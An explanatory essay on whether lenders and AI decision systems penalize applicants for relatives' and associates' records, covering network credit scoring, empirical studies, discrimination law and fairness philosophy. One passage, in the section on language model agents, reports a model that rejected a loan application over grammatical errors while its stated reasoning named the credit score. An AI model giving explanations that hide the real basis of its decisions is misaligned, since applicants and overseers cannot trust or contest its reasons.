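# Do AI decision systems penalize people for information about their relatives and associates?

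## How information about relatives and associates enters a decision

Lenders, courts, employers and insurers make decisions about individuals, but the files they use usually contain information about other people too. A loan file may show an account that the applicant holds with a former husband. A job applicant may mention a disabled child. Associate information is information like this about a person's relatives, friends, colleagues or other contacts. A person's own record covers their own conduct and circumstances, such as whether they repaid their last loan. Software now makes or prepares many of these decisions, and some of it runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems may treat people worse because of someone they know, even when their own records are as good as other people's.

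A hypothetical applicant, Ruth, asks a bank for a $12,000 loan to buy a used car. She earns $48,000 a year and has never missed a payment in six years of borrowing. Her brother Daniel stopped paying a personal loan two years ago, and his lender wrote it off. Ruth did not co-sign that loan, shares no account with Daniel and lives in another city. Whether Daniel's default should affect the bank's decision about Ruth depends partly on how the bank learns of it.

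### Four routes to the bank

Ruth may mention the default herself. Suppose she writes in the form's comments box that watching her brother Daniel default made her careful with money. She means this as a point in her favour, but the default is now in the application. People tell software about third parties quite freely. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The paper is about interdependent privacy, where one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share, as Daniel's depends here on what Ruth writes.

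The default may also appear in a stored record that the system reads, such as a credit file, a bank statement or an AI assistant's memory of its user. British credit agencies have fairly strict rules for linking people's files. TransUnion's *Credit Reference Agency Information Notice (CRAIN)* (2024), shared with Equifax and Experian, explains that the agencies link people who hold a joint account, apply for credit together or receive a joint court judgment for debt. Lenders may then check the linked person's history. Marriage or a shared address does not create a link without joint credit. *Credit*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, adds that guarantors are also linked in some situations, and that people can ask the agencies to remove a link once the joint account closes. Under these rules, Ruth's credit report would not lead a lender to Daniel.

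Bank statements reveal more about an applicant's relatives and associates. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested language models on the questions that mortgage officers ask about these statements. Its sample statement, for a fictitious John Homeowner, includes a $500 transfer from Alice Homeowner. If Ruth sends Daniel $200 a month with the note "for the collectors", her statement shows both the payments and the note.

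User memory, the facts an assistant saves from earlier conversations and uses in later ones, is also a stored record. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. In 96% of cases they found no request from the user to save anything, and 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it. They sorted entries by the type of information, not by whom it concerned, so their figures don't show how many were about relatives. In the *OP-Bench* (2026) tests, assistants retrieved memories that were wholly irrelevant to the question, and the models gave more attention to memory than to the question. So if Ruth asked her assistant in March how to help Daniel with his creditors, that conversation may affect its advice in June, when she asks which car loan to apply for. The decision in this case is the assistant's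 recommendation, which comes before any bank sees an application.

A lender can also compute a score from an applicant's network of contacts. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) describes a company, Lenddo, that reportedly scored applicants partly on who their online friends were and on information about those friends. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) uses mobile phone data and social network analysis. A patent on Google Patents, *Authorization and authentication based on an individual's social network*, describes the most direct version, in which the lender averages the credit ratings of the applicant's eligible contacts and rejects the application if the average falls below a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 650 and Ruth has eight eligible contacts, including her brother Daniel, with an average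 rating of 660. Daniel defaults, and his rating falls from 660 to 540. This lowers the average by 15 points, to 645, so the lender rejects Ruth's application without needing to know that Daniel is her brother.

Finally, a model may infer the default when no record states it. It might see monthly transfers to a man with Ruth's surname and conclude that he is in financial trouble and that she is supporting him, when he could equally be a student. Dash and colleagues give a harmless example of the same kind of guess, in which a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored a note that the user likes Nirvana. They had another model check the stored entries against each user's full history. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some low ratings arose because it could not see files that users had uploaded.

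A payer's name alone can change how a model classifies a deposit in an applicant's account. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits from named people into bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. The experiment did not measure loan decisions.

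### The associate penalty

To say that Daniel's default hurts Ruth is to compare two versions of her application. The associate penalty is the expected decision with the adverse fact about the associate, minus the expected decision with a neutral fact, everything else equal:

associate penalty = E[decision | adverse fact] − E[decision | neutral fact]

Suppose a system approves Ruth in 90 of 100 runs when her file mentions that her brother moved to Denver two years ago, and in 78 of 100 when it mentions that he defaulted two years ago. The penalty is −12 percentage points. (For an interest rate, where higher is worse for Ruth, a harmful effect is positive.) The definition uses expected decisions because a language model can give different answers to the same file, so a single run of each version is weak evidence. The neutral fact is also about the brother because otherwise the difference might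 come from mentioning family or adding a sentence. A paired test compares two files that are identical except for one fact.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) defines disparity in much the same way, as the change in a decision when one signal varies and everything else stays constant. The study varied the applicant's own name, as a cue to race and gender, so its results do not bear on associates. Its measurements do suggest outcomes to check besides approval. The lending task recorded both the approval decision and an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5, because a borrower can get the loan and still pay more for it. In one condition, the model could request another piece of information before deciding. A demand for three more documents would burden Ruth even if she were then approved.

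They also counted flips, meaning changes in the decision from one version to the other. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If Daniel's default turned five approvals into refusals and five refusals into approvals across 100 matched pairs, the associate penalty would be zero, but the flip rate would be 10%.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) applies the same design to user memory. It keeps the scenario, the question and the saved facts fixed and changes one line of what the assistant believes about the user. The user states that line in some versions, while in others the model writes it into its own notes after an unrelated chat, which is close to what would happen with Ruth's conversation about Daniel's creditors.

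### Direct relevance and evidence

A penalty of −12 points is not necessarily unjust. If Daniel were the co-signer on Ruth's car loan, the bank would be relying on his promise to pay, so his default would be directly relevant to the loan. Other facts about associates are directly relevant too. A shared account gives someone else access to the money that should cover the repayments. A dependant's care costs reduce what the borrower has left each month. Outside lending, a purchasing manager whose brother owns one of the bidding firms has a conflict of interest, even if both are honest.

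TransUnion says people who have joint credit are linked because if your partner goes bankrupt, you may have to help repay those debts before your own. Some information that seems to be about an associate is part of the person's own record. If Ruth had taken out a phone contract in her own name for Daniel to use, and he had stopped paying, the default would go on her file. The ICO gives this explanation for a customer who took out a contract for an ex-partner.

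In the original example, Daniel has no part in the loan, so his default can matter only as evidence about Ruth, on the theory that people close to defaulters are more likely to default. The same theory can also work in an applicant's favour. *No credit history* (2016), the INFORMS announcement of the study by Wei and colleagues, noted that financially responsible friends help an applicant even if they don't co-sign.

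One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the bank already knew everything about Ruth's own finances and habits. A co-signer's default would still matter, but the bank would learn nothing new from a default that served only as evidence about her.

The harder cases fall in between. Ruth may have no legal duty towards Daniel but still spend all her savings to help him if he faces eviction. That would directly affect her ability to repay, but the bank would be guessing from the fact that they are siblings. The British agencies avoid this guess by requiring joint credit before they link two people. A language model given Ruth's bank statements has no such rule unless someone provides one.

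### Homophily, proxies and discrimination

The case for treating associates as evidence rests largely on homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like them. Wei and colleagues assume homophily in their model of credit scoring and show that data about friends then reduce a lender's uncertainty about a borrower. Two people with identical financial histories can therefore receive different scores because they know different people.

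In that model, people become friends because they enjoy the company of similar people, but Ruth did not choose Daniel as her brother. Siblings may resemble each other for other reasons, such as a shared upbringing or genes (which Hussain and colleagues list alongside homophily as a source of correlation between people's data). Evidence about friends does not show whether siblings are also similar in how they repay loans.

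Homophily also makes information about associates a proxy, which is a variable that carries information about another variable the decision does not openly use. If people mostly befriend others of their own ethnic group, and one group defaults more often because it has less money, then the number of defaulters among an applicant's friends carries information about her ethnicity. A lender that used this number could lower that group's scores even if its formula left out ethnicity.

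Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination involving protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in American law, is treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A score based on whether a person's friends have defaulted on loans would raise a question of indirect discrimination. American lending rules long covered this form under an "effects test", but *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, reports that the federal consumer finance regulator removed the test effective 21 July 2026.

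Discrimination by association means treating a person worse because someone connected to them has a protected characteristic. Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, stresses that the victim need not belong to the protected group. The bank would be discriminating by association if it refused Ruth because Daniel is disabled, but not if it refused her because he defaulted, since a bad debt is not a protected characteristic.

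### What a language model agent changes

A fixed scoring formula uses inputs that someone listed in advance. If the list has no field for a brother's debts, they cannot affect the score. If it has one, as in the patent, anyone with the formula can calculate how much Daniel's default lowers Ruth's score.

A language model agent, a system built on a large language model that reads files, uses tools and takes actions for someone, has no fixed list of inputs. It reads free text, and the details that influence its decision can change with the wording. Its explanation doesn't reliably identify those details. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) includes a loan application for $3,064 from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English. It rejected a version with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors, and the quoted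 part of its reasoning gave the credit score as the reason. Grammar is part of the applicant's own writing, so this example doesn't show a penalty for associates, but a remark about a brother could also affect a decision without appearing in the explanation.

How much discretion the model has depends on the system's design. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a simple design in which one model decides from the application text and a fixed guidebook, and contrasts it with systems that can also look up information from third parties. Such a lookup could bring in facts about Daniel that Ruth never supplied. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank with a narrower task. It extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications for exceptions,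 missing information and possible violations. The written policies narrow which information is relevant, although a model still interprets the text.

Mortgage firms have already begun to use such agents, according to Toles and colleagues. In their tests, when a question called for a list of transactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the best overall score, wrongly included at least one transaction in 36.7% of cases and never left out one that belonged. A model that errs this way seems more likely to wrongly include a transfer to a brother, which would be unhelpful for someone like Ruth.

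### Four views of when it is acceptable

Some people argue that if a brother's or a friend's debts help predict repayment, a lender may use them like any other data. They add that this can help people with no borrowing history of their own get credit.

Others hold that people should answer only for themselves. On this view, even if Daniel's default predicts something about Ruth, it is not a reason to refuse her, because she did not cause it and could not have prevented it.

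Discrimination law treats different kinds of facts differently, so a lender may be free to consider the debts of an applicant's brother but not the brother's race or disability. Considering the debts becomes a legal problem when they act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, or when a rule about them disadvantages a protected group more than others and the applicable law recognizes indirect discrimination.

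According to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, whether a fact is used appropriately depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. On this view, a bank may consider what Ruth chose to write on its form, but her assistant should not use a conversation about helping Daniel in a decision about her car loan.

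## The view that associates are useful evidence in lending

Network-based credit scoring uses information about an applicant's contacts to estimate the applicant's own risk. The case for it starts with people who have thin files, which are credit records too short for a lender to judge, such as a student's or a recent immigrant's. Cautious lenders turn these people down, so they never build the record that would get them accepted. According to INFORMS, hundreds of millions of people in poor and developing countries lack access to credit for this reason.

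Ruth has six years of repayments on record, but at 22 she had none. If her close friends at the time were all repaying their loans, a lender that considered this might have approved her without a co-signer. The same lender would have counted a friend's default against her. The argument for accepting this is that lenders who ignore useful information make more mistakes, and that reliable borrowers are refused loans or charged higher interest as a result.

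### How much a friend's record should count

Wei and colleagues worked out how much weight a lender should give to information about an applicant's friend. In their model, every person has a type, a number representing their true creditworthiness. The lender can't observe the type, but sees a signal, such as an ordinary credit score, which equals the type plus a random error. The signal's precision, c, is 1 divided by the variance of that error, so it is high for a long, reliable record and low for a thin credit file.

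Friendships also depend on type, which is how the model represents homophily. When two people meet, they learn each other's type and how well they get on, which the model treats as a random match value. They become friends if the match value is larger than the gap between their types. Under the paper's chosen distribution, the probability of this is e^(−gap²/2). Two people of the same type who meet always become friends, and the probability falls to 61% at a gap of 1 and about 1% at a gap of 3.

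Now suppose a lender sees a friendship between two people whose signals are far apart. Such friendships are rare in the model, so the likelier explanation is that the signals are partly wrong, and the lender should move the two estimates towards each other. For a whole network, the best estimates are

scores = c × M⁻¹ × y

where y is the list of everyone's signals and M⁻¹ is the inverse of the precision matrix M. M has a row and a column for each person. Its diagonal holds c plus that person's number of friends, and elsewhere it has −1 for each pair of friends and 0 for each pair who are not friends. With only two people, who are friends, the formula reduces to

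applicant's score = ((c + 1) × own signal + friend's signal) ÷ (c + 2)

If Ruth has a signal of 0 and her friend Tom has a signal of −3, her score is (2 × 0 − 3) ÷ 3, or −1, when c is 1, and −3 ÷ 6, or −0.5, when c is 4. Her score would be 0 in both cases if Tom's signal were 0, so a fuller record halves the associate penalty. To illustrate the effect on interest rates, Wei and colleagues convert scores into repayment probabilities. On their curve, a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, −0.5 to 38% and −1 to 27%, but the scale is arbitrary, so these figures don't measure the size of the effect on a real loan. The friendship raises Tom's score by as much as it lowers Ruth's. At c = 1, his score rises from −3 to −2.

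The original calculation uses the same c for everyone, but it also works with a separate value for each person. If Ruth has a thin file (c = 1) and Tom's bad record is well documented (c = 4), her score falls to −1.33. If the two values are swapped, it falls only to −0.33. The formula treats good and bad information alike, so applicants with thin files gain the most from a reliable friend and lose the most from one who defaults. A lender can't give them the full benefit without exposing them to the harm, unless it deliberately ignores bad information about their friends.

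Each friend counts for less when an applicant has more of them. If Ruth has eight friends and c = 1, her own signal makes up 20% of her score and each friend's makes up 10%. If the other seven friends have signals of 0, Tom lowers her score by 0.3 points instead of 1. But the eight friends together make up 80% of her score, and even at c = 4 they make up 62%.

Friends of friends also affect an applicant's score. Wei and colleagues give the example of a person with three friends who don't know each other. At c = 1, each friend's score is based 60% on their own signal, 20% on that of their shared friend, and 10% on that of each of the other two. The weights shrink with distance in the network, and Wei and colleagues conclude that a lender can get most of the benefit from an applicant's direct contacts alone.

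Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information*, extended this approach to finances and friendships that change over time. In their model, too, each additional tie makes the lender's estimate more precise. Both papers assume homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and deduce its consequences, so neither shows how closely real borrowers resemble the people they know.

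### Evidence from real loans

The resemblance is strong between parents and children. Economists at the University of Copenhagen matched some 30 million personal loans, held by roughly 5 million Danish adults up to the age of 45, with government records on the borrowers and their parents. According to Financial Advisor's *This Is One Inheritance You Don't Want*, 5% of 30-year-olds whose parents showed no sign of financial trouble were at least 60 days late on a loan at the end of the year, compared with 23% of those whose parents were in trouble. The gap persisted at all levels of parental income.

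The University of Copenhagen (2019) reports that the banks' interest rates did not fully reflect the risk linked to family background. The banks could apparently have learned more about this risk from the parents' default than from the borrower's own file alone. This is probably the best empirical support for the view, since it suggests that someone bore the cost of the banks lacking or not using this information. But the finding is about parents, and it doesn't show how much a brother's default would add. Also, 77% of the 30-year-olds with parents in trouble were not in trouble themselves.

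The closest test for friends and other contacts is by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, who had phone-call records for about 22,000 people with new credit cards. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Adding phone data raised the AUC of one type of model, a random forest, from 0.899 to 0.922. The model therefore ranked about 92 in 100 pairs of defaulters and repayers correctly, up from 90, which is a useful gain for a lender with many customers.

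But phone data include both how the applicant uses a phone and whether the people they call are behind on their debts. When the researchers separated these, contacts' arrears did not improve a model that already included the applicant's own calling behaviour. On this evidence, a lender might learn something from Ruth's phone habits and nothing further from Tom's default.

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, also found that phone use predicts repayment. They matched call records to repayment on credit from a South American telecom company. The fifth of customers they rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth they rated safest. For people with thin credit files, the method predicted repayment better than models that used credit bureau data, and it worked about as well for people with no file. The result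 supports using alternative data in general, but it weakens the case for using data about associates, because a lender that can assess someone with a thin file from their own behaviour has less need to ask about other people's debts.

*Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks* (Westland, Phan and Tan, 2018), a smaller study, reports that the shape of a borrower's call network matters, such as how many people they call and how those people are connected. It examined 784 loans, apparently in the Philippines, 19% of them in default. Network measures alone explained 5.5% of the variation in profit. The terms and default history of the loans explained 82%, and adding both network and location data raised this to 86%.

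I would give the comparison little weight, because it was made without actual profit figures. It counts profit as principal times interest for a good loan and zero for a defaulted one, so the loan data were bound to explain most of it. The calls also date from the year after each loan began, so a lender could not have used them when deciding whether to lend.

The largest reported gain comes from Prosper, an American website where members lend to each other. Li, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness of Classification Using Users’ Social Relationships in Online Peer-To-Peer Lending*, applied a version of Wei and colleagues' score to about a million Prosper loan records. A random forest classified 75% of the test records correctly as high or low risk without the score and 92% with it. Among high-risk loans, accuracy rose from 60% to 87%.

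Much of this improvement may have little to do with friends. A tie in the study means one member lent money to another. The score also includes the borrower's own loan history, which the model without the score did not have. The data had about 40 records per borrower, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so the model could often learn about a borrower from that person's other records. A fair test would have given both models the borrower's history and only one of them the contacts.

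The study is more informative about how erratic such a score can be. In one group of 21 loans with the same amount, interest rates and rating, the model without the social score classified every loan as high risk. When the researchers added the score, the model moved ten to low risk and left eleven at high risk. A better score did not reliably bring a better result, since a loan with a social score of 0.897 moved to low risk while one with 0.995 stayed at high risk. The researchers also tested hypothetical changes to borrowers' networks, swapping the numbers of good and bad contacts or halving or doubling both. On average, 7% of these changes flipped the model's prediction.

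Newer work is mostly about other kinds of network. *DefaultGNN* (2026) predicts company defaults from records of who buys from whom. In a simulation with Techfin Ratings, a licensed credit rating agency, adding its scores to the agency's own raised the share of companies eligible for credit from 51.6% to 58.5%, and the share of sole proprietors from 36.1% to 47.2%. Default rates among the eligible firms stayed the same or fell slightly. Supporters of network scoring hope for this outcome, in which more applicants are approved without a higher default rate. However, a customer who goes bankrupt may leave a supplier with unpaid invoices, which makes the customer's finances directly relevant to the supplier's, whereas Ruth loses no money if Tom defaults.

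*Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) used a network with over 31 million nodes, but the network links borrowers to their own instalments, card histories and other transactions. Network models alone did little better than a strong conventional model, and combining the two gave the best results.

### Lenddo and current practice

Lenddo, the company whose reported methods prompted much of this research, operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, where many people lacked formal credit records. It asked applicants for access to their online accounts. Wei and colleagues list Facebook, Gmail, Twitter, LinkedIn, Yahoo and Microsoft Live, and sometimes phone activity, all with the consent of the applicant but not of the applicant's friends. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, writes that Lenddo asked for Facebook logins and reportedly refused people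 whose friends were late with their payments.

It is much less clear how many lenders score people by their contacts today. The patent on averaging contacts' credit ratings shows that someone thought the method worth protecting, but not that any lender has used it. In Britain, credit agencies link two people's files only if they have joint credit, which leaves little room for the method in ordinary credit reports.

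*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) says that alternative data in a broader sense are widely used in Africa, partly because credit bureaus cover so few people there and partly because mobile-money services record transactions. These records are mainly about the applicant, but they also show whom the applicant pays and who pays them.

The paper cites research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile loan service, which 34% of eligible people took up. The loans made households about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. This suggests that lending to people without credit files can help them, but it doesn't show that a lender needs data on their friends' debts to do so.

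### How borrowers might respond

If friends affect credit scores, people have a reason to choose their friends differently. Wei and colleagues added this to their model by letting people care about their score as well as their friends' company. In the model, people then turn down friendships with anyone less creditworthy unless they get on especially well. Since both sides must agree to a friendship, everyone ends up with fewer friends, and those friends are more like them.

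When people become more selective about their friends, each remaining friend reveals more about the applicant, but there are fewer of them. Whether the lender's score becomes more accurate depends on how good people's own records are. Suppose the average number of friends falls from ten to five. By the paper's formula, the precision of the score rises from 12 to 14 if individual records are good (c = 4), but falls from 6 to 5 if they are poor (c = 1). The INFORMS announcement mentions only the improvement, but in the paper accuracy can also fall when individual records are poor, which is when lenders most need the extra information.

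People with low scores also start to avoid each other. In another version of the model, with two types of borrower, a friendship between two low types gives the lender more reason to classify them both as low. High types avoid low types even more. A little avoidance among low types improves their expected scores, but too much leaves them with so few friends that the lender can identify them that way. The authors acknowledge the awkward implication that poorer borrowers may be better off if others like them avoid them to some extent.

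Yildirim, one of the authors, said in the announcement that it was unclear how much segregation would result and whether the better access to credit would be worth it. The authors also point out that applicants might pay creditworthy people to pose as friends, which would make the scores less informative. Their analysis supports using ties that people keep for their own sake, such as phone calls and kinship. Casual connections on a social network are easier to add and drop. Ruth could remove Tom from her contacts before applying for a loan, but Daniel would still be her brother.

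Dellarocas, another co-author, sees a benefit in the pressure that such scores create. If his behaviour affected his friends' credit, he said, "there will be a lot of pressure on me to behave responsibly". In a small example in the paper, four low-type people can each make an effort to become a high type. When none of them are friends, each succeeds with probability 1/5. When all are friends, each one's effort makes the others' more worthwhile, and the probability is 1/2. Both situations are stable, because no pair would gain by adding or ending a single friendship.

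The example assumes that everybody prefers high-type friends. If people instead prefer friends like themselves, the pressure can work in the other direction, and someone surrounded by low types who make little effort may make less effort too. The paper compares its result with evidence from group lending, where social ties changed in ways that reduced defaults, but notes that group lending is a different practice. Pressure can also only work on people who are able to pay. If Daniel defaulted because he lost his job, worrying about his sister's credit score would not have given him the money to repay.

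### Disparities between groups

Wei and colleagues warn that network scores could act as proxies for race, sex or other characteristics that American credit law protects. Their formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect for Ruth and another applicant, Leila, who both have a signal of 0 and eight friends. Ruth's friends have an average signal of 0, while Leila's average −1 because she and most of her friends belong to an ethnic group with less money. At c = 1, Ruth's score is 0 and Leila's is −0.8. At c = 4, Leila's is still −0.62.

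In the model, people choose friends by creditworthiness, so this adjustment makes the scores more accurate. If Leila's friends are the people she grew up with, their signals are weaker evidence about her than the formula treats them as, and the lender has lowered her score too much. Real friendships form for both kinds of reason, and a lender would need data on ethnicity to find out how much each contributes. The Prosper records contain no demographic data, so Li and colleagues could not compare groups.

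In the INFORMS announcement, the authors suggest giving more weight to the applicant's own actions as one remedy. If the lender raised the weight on Leila's own signal from 20% to 60%, her score would improve from −0.8 to −0.4. But the lender would also make less use of information about friends when assessing applicants with thin files, who were the reason for using that information.

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues propose that lenders use phone data only to help applicants, never to penalize them. Under such a rule, Tom's default would leave Ruth's score at 0, while a friend with a signal of 3 would still raise it to 1 at c = 1. This keeps most of network scoring's appeal for people with thin files, but it may be hard to sustain. Once a lender offers better terms to applicants with reliable friends, the remaining applicants are riskier on average than the original group. A lender that sets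 its rates by each group's actual losses would eventually charge them more, so Tom's default would still raise Ruth's rate.

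## The view that people should answer only for themselves

Even if supporters of network scoring are right that people whose siblings have defaulted default more often themselves, whatever their race, sex or health, many people would still object to charging Ruth more because of Daniel. They might say that she doesn't deserve the burden, that she could not have avoided it, that the bank is failing to treat her as an individual, or that it wrongs her just by what it believes about her. These arguments are easy to confuse, but they would protect different people if accepted, and some apply to lending much better than others.

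### Desert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides a typical desert claim into a deserver, the thing deserved and a "desert base", the feature of the deserver that makes them deserve it. A student deserves a high grade, for example, because she did excellent work. If Ruth deserved a higher interest rate, something about her would have to justify it. She is the sister of a man who defaulted, but nobody would blame her for that.

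The US Constitution forbids "corruption of blood" as a punishment for treason. Under old English law, this penalty for treason or felony meant that the offender's descendants could not inherit through him. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that the ban stopped Congress from extending the consequences of guilt "beyond the person of its author". English defenders of taking traitors' property had argued that fear for his family might deter a man who had no fear for himself. Dellarocas makes a milder version of this argument, that people will behave more responsibly if their debts hurt their friends' credit.

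A lender can reply that an interest rate is a price and involves no blame. The legal philosopher Eidelson makes a similar point about affirmative action in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*. Critics say affirmative action holds people responsible for wrongs they did not commit. He answers that real policies use race as an imperfect proxy or to gain the benefits of integration, and that neither use treats race itself as a measure of what someone deserves. Ruth's bank could likewise say that it does not treat Daniel's default as a measure of what she deserves.

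If the bank ignores a sibling's default, other borrowers may have to cover the cost. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers have a sibling in default, and each of those 100 costs the bank an extra $200 on average. The bank can charge each of them $200 more, or charge all 1,000 borrowers $20 more. The other 900 did nothing to deserve a surcharge either. I think spreading the cost is better, because $20 is easier to bear and because families already in financial trouble would otherwise face the larger surcharge too. But both reasons concern hardship, and they would apply equally to a borrower whose extra risk came from her own illness.

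The desert argument is therefore strongest against decisions meant to punish or to judge merit. A court that lengthened Ruth's sentence to punish her for Daniel's crime would clearly be giving her a punishment she didn't deserve. A bank that raises her rate may be treating her unfairly, but it isn't necessarily claiming that she deserves to pay more.

### Control

The control argument doesn't depend on blame. *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice* notes that desert is always a moral matter, while people can be responsible for something in a merely prudential sense. If Ruth put her savings into a risky investment and lost them, she would be responsible for the loss without deserving it. But she had no say in Daniel's default, and she did not choose to have him as a brother.

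Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes the legal principle behind this argument, which is that nobody should be disadvantaged by an attribute they had no active part in acquiring or cannot change. She argues that AI systems create new attributes of this kind. A person might be able to change such an attribute in theory, but in practice has no control over it. She calls this artificial immutability and gives five sources of it, which all could affect Ruth if a lender scored her on her friends:

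- Opacity: Ruth doesn't know that the lender looks at her friends at all.
- Vagueness: the lender tells her that friends matter, but not which ones or how much.
- Instability: the model changes, so the friends who helped her score in March hurt it in June.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the lender collects traces that she leaves without thinking about them, such as clicks and browsing history.
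- Lack of a social concept: the model puts her in a group that no one has a word for, such as people whose posts use certain words at similar rates.

Wachter's examples include loan applicants whom lenders reject because their Facebook friends have defaulted. She doubts that transparency would solve the problem, since knowing about a criterion does little for someone who can't change it. An applicant rejected because of her brother's default, for example, can't change their relationship, even if the bank explains exactly how it used the default.

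The control argument covers too much. Ruth would also have no control over losing her $48,000 salary if her employer closed, yet a bank could hardly ignore the loss. Wachter accepts that some uncontrollable traits are fair criteria where there is a proven or intuitive connection, such as eyesight for pilots, and she leaves open when using an immutable trait is justified. So the argument puts the burden on the bank to show that Daniel's default is relevant enough, and a bank with good data on siblings might be able to do so. The Danish figures on parents suggest that such data could exist. The evidence for friends and other contacts is much weaker.

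### Relatives and chosen friends

Ruth has some control over whether she stays friends with Tom. If the bank announced that it would deduct 20 points for every friend in default, the rule would be clear and stable, and she could avoid the penalty by dropping him. She would then have little to complain about under the control argument, even though the bank would be rewarding her for abandoning a friend in trouble.

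Wachter discusses a similar gap in the law's older idea of immutability. People can change their religion or avoid pregnancy, but it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so to escape discrimination. The same seems true of friendship. Freedom of association protects Ruth here by letting her choose her company without being penalized for it.

The American rule against guilt by association protects freedom of association from the state. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants, and some supporters used violence or threats to enforce it. A state court held the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and many individual participants liable for the merchants' losses, which it put at more than $1.2 million. The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). It held that a person is not liable merely for belonging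 to a group in which some members committed violence. Liability based on membership requires that the group itself had unlawful aims and that the person specifically intended to further them.

By that standard, Tom's default could not count against Ruth, since being his friend doesn't mean she wanted him to default. But the case concerned legal liability for political activity, and neither it nor the ban on corruption of blood governs how a private bank predicts repayment. They support only the general principle, by showing that American law has long refused to punish people for their relatives or associates, even where doing so might deter wrongdoing.

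The line between relatives and friends is also less clean than it looks. Ruth can't stop being Daniel's sister, but she can stop sending him $200 a month. A model that penalizes the transfers penalizes something she controls, and it gives her a reason to cut him off. She would need the protection that friends need, even though he is a relative. (The bank can still count what the payments cost her, whoever receives them.)

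### Respect for individuals

In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only people of certain ancestry vote for the trustees of a trust for Native Hawaiians. The Court said it demeans a person "to be judged by ancestry instead of by his or her own merit". The case was about race, but Ruth could make a similar objection to being judged on information about her brother.

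Eidelson argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they make their own choices and partly shape their own characters. Respecting them as individuals therefore means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and reasonably available. He calls this the character condition. An agency condition also requires that predictions leave room for people to decide differently in future. Both conditions allow the use of statistics. In his example, an employer rejects a job applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The employer fails to respect the applicant as an individual because it ignores what he has since made of himself.

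The relevant evidence about Ruth is her six years of payments. A bank that considered only Daniel's default would violate the character condition, while one that considered all the evidence and then adjusted her rate slightly might not. Eidelson doesn't define "reasonable" weight, so it is unclear how slight the adjustment must be. The formula by Wei and colleagues would give Ruth's own good record 83% of the weight if she had one friend, but only 38% if she had eight. Giving her record 83% seems reasonable, but 38% is harder to defend because her friends would count for more than everything she has done herself.

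The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has a different account, which Munch and Knudsen quote and criticize in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. He holds that you treat someone as an individual if and only if you take into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available to you, statistical or not. On his account, if Daniel's default predicts anything about Ruth, a bank that deliberately ignored it would be failing to treat her as an individual. Eidelson objects that this turns a special duty to other people into a general duty to use evidence carefully. I agree, because someone who says "treat me as an individual" is not usually asking for a more thorough search of her relatives' finances.

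Munch and Knudsen propose judging evidence by whether it tracks a person's agency. In one of their examples, a father in an emergency room runs to the first person he sees in a white coat. The stereotype he relies on is harmless because being a doctor explains both the coat and the ability to help. When an admissions officer infers from a student's name that he may be a criminal, nothing about the student's own intentions supports the inference. Daniel's default looks more like the second case. His and Ruth's shared upbringing may have affected how they both handle money, but Ruth's payments are much more direct evidence of how she handles hers.

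The company people choose can reveal more about them. Munch and Knudsen describe a well-qualified college applicant, Muhammad, who joined a bad crew and took part in its graffiti and disorderly conduct. His referees explain that he did so only because of the group, but the admissions officer rejects him as a petty criminal. Munch and Knudsen think the officer wrongly treats the group's acts as Muhammad's alone, though they concede that it could reflect badly on him if he knew what he was getting into when he joined. Unlike Muhammad, who joined in the group's acts, Ruth took no part in Tom's borrowing, and she may have met him years before he got into debt.

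The respect argument helps people with little credit history the least. When Ruth was 22 and had never borrowed, the bank had no repayment history to overlook. The character condition would still require it to consider other evidence of her choices that it could reasonably get, such as two years of rent payments. If there were no such evidence, Eidelson's account would not stop the bank from relying on information about her friends.

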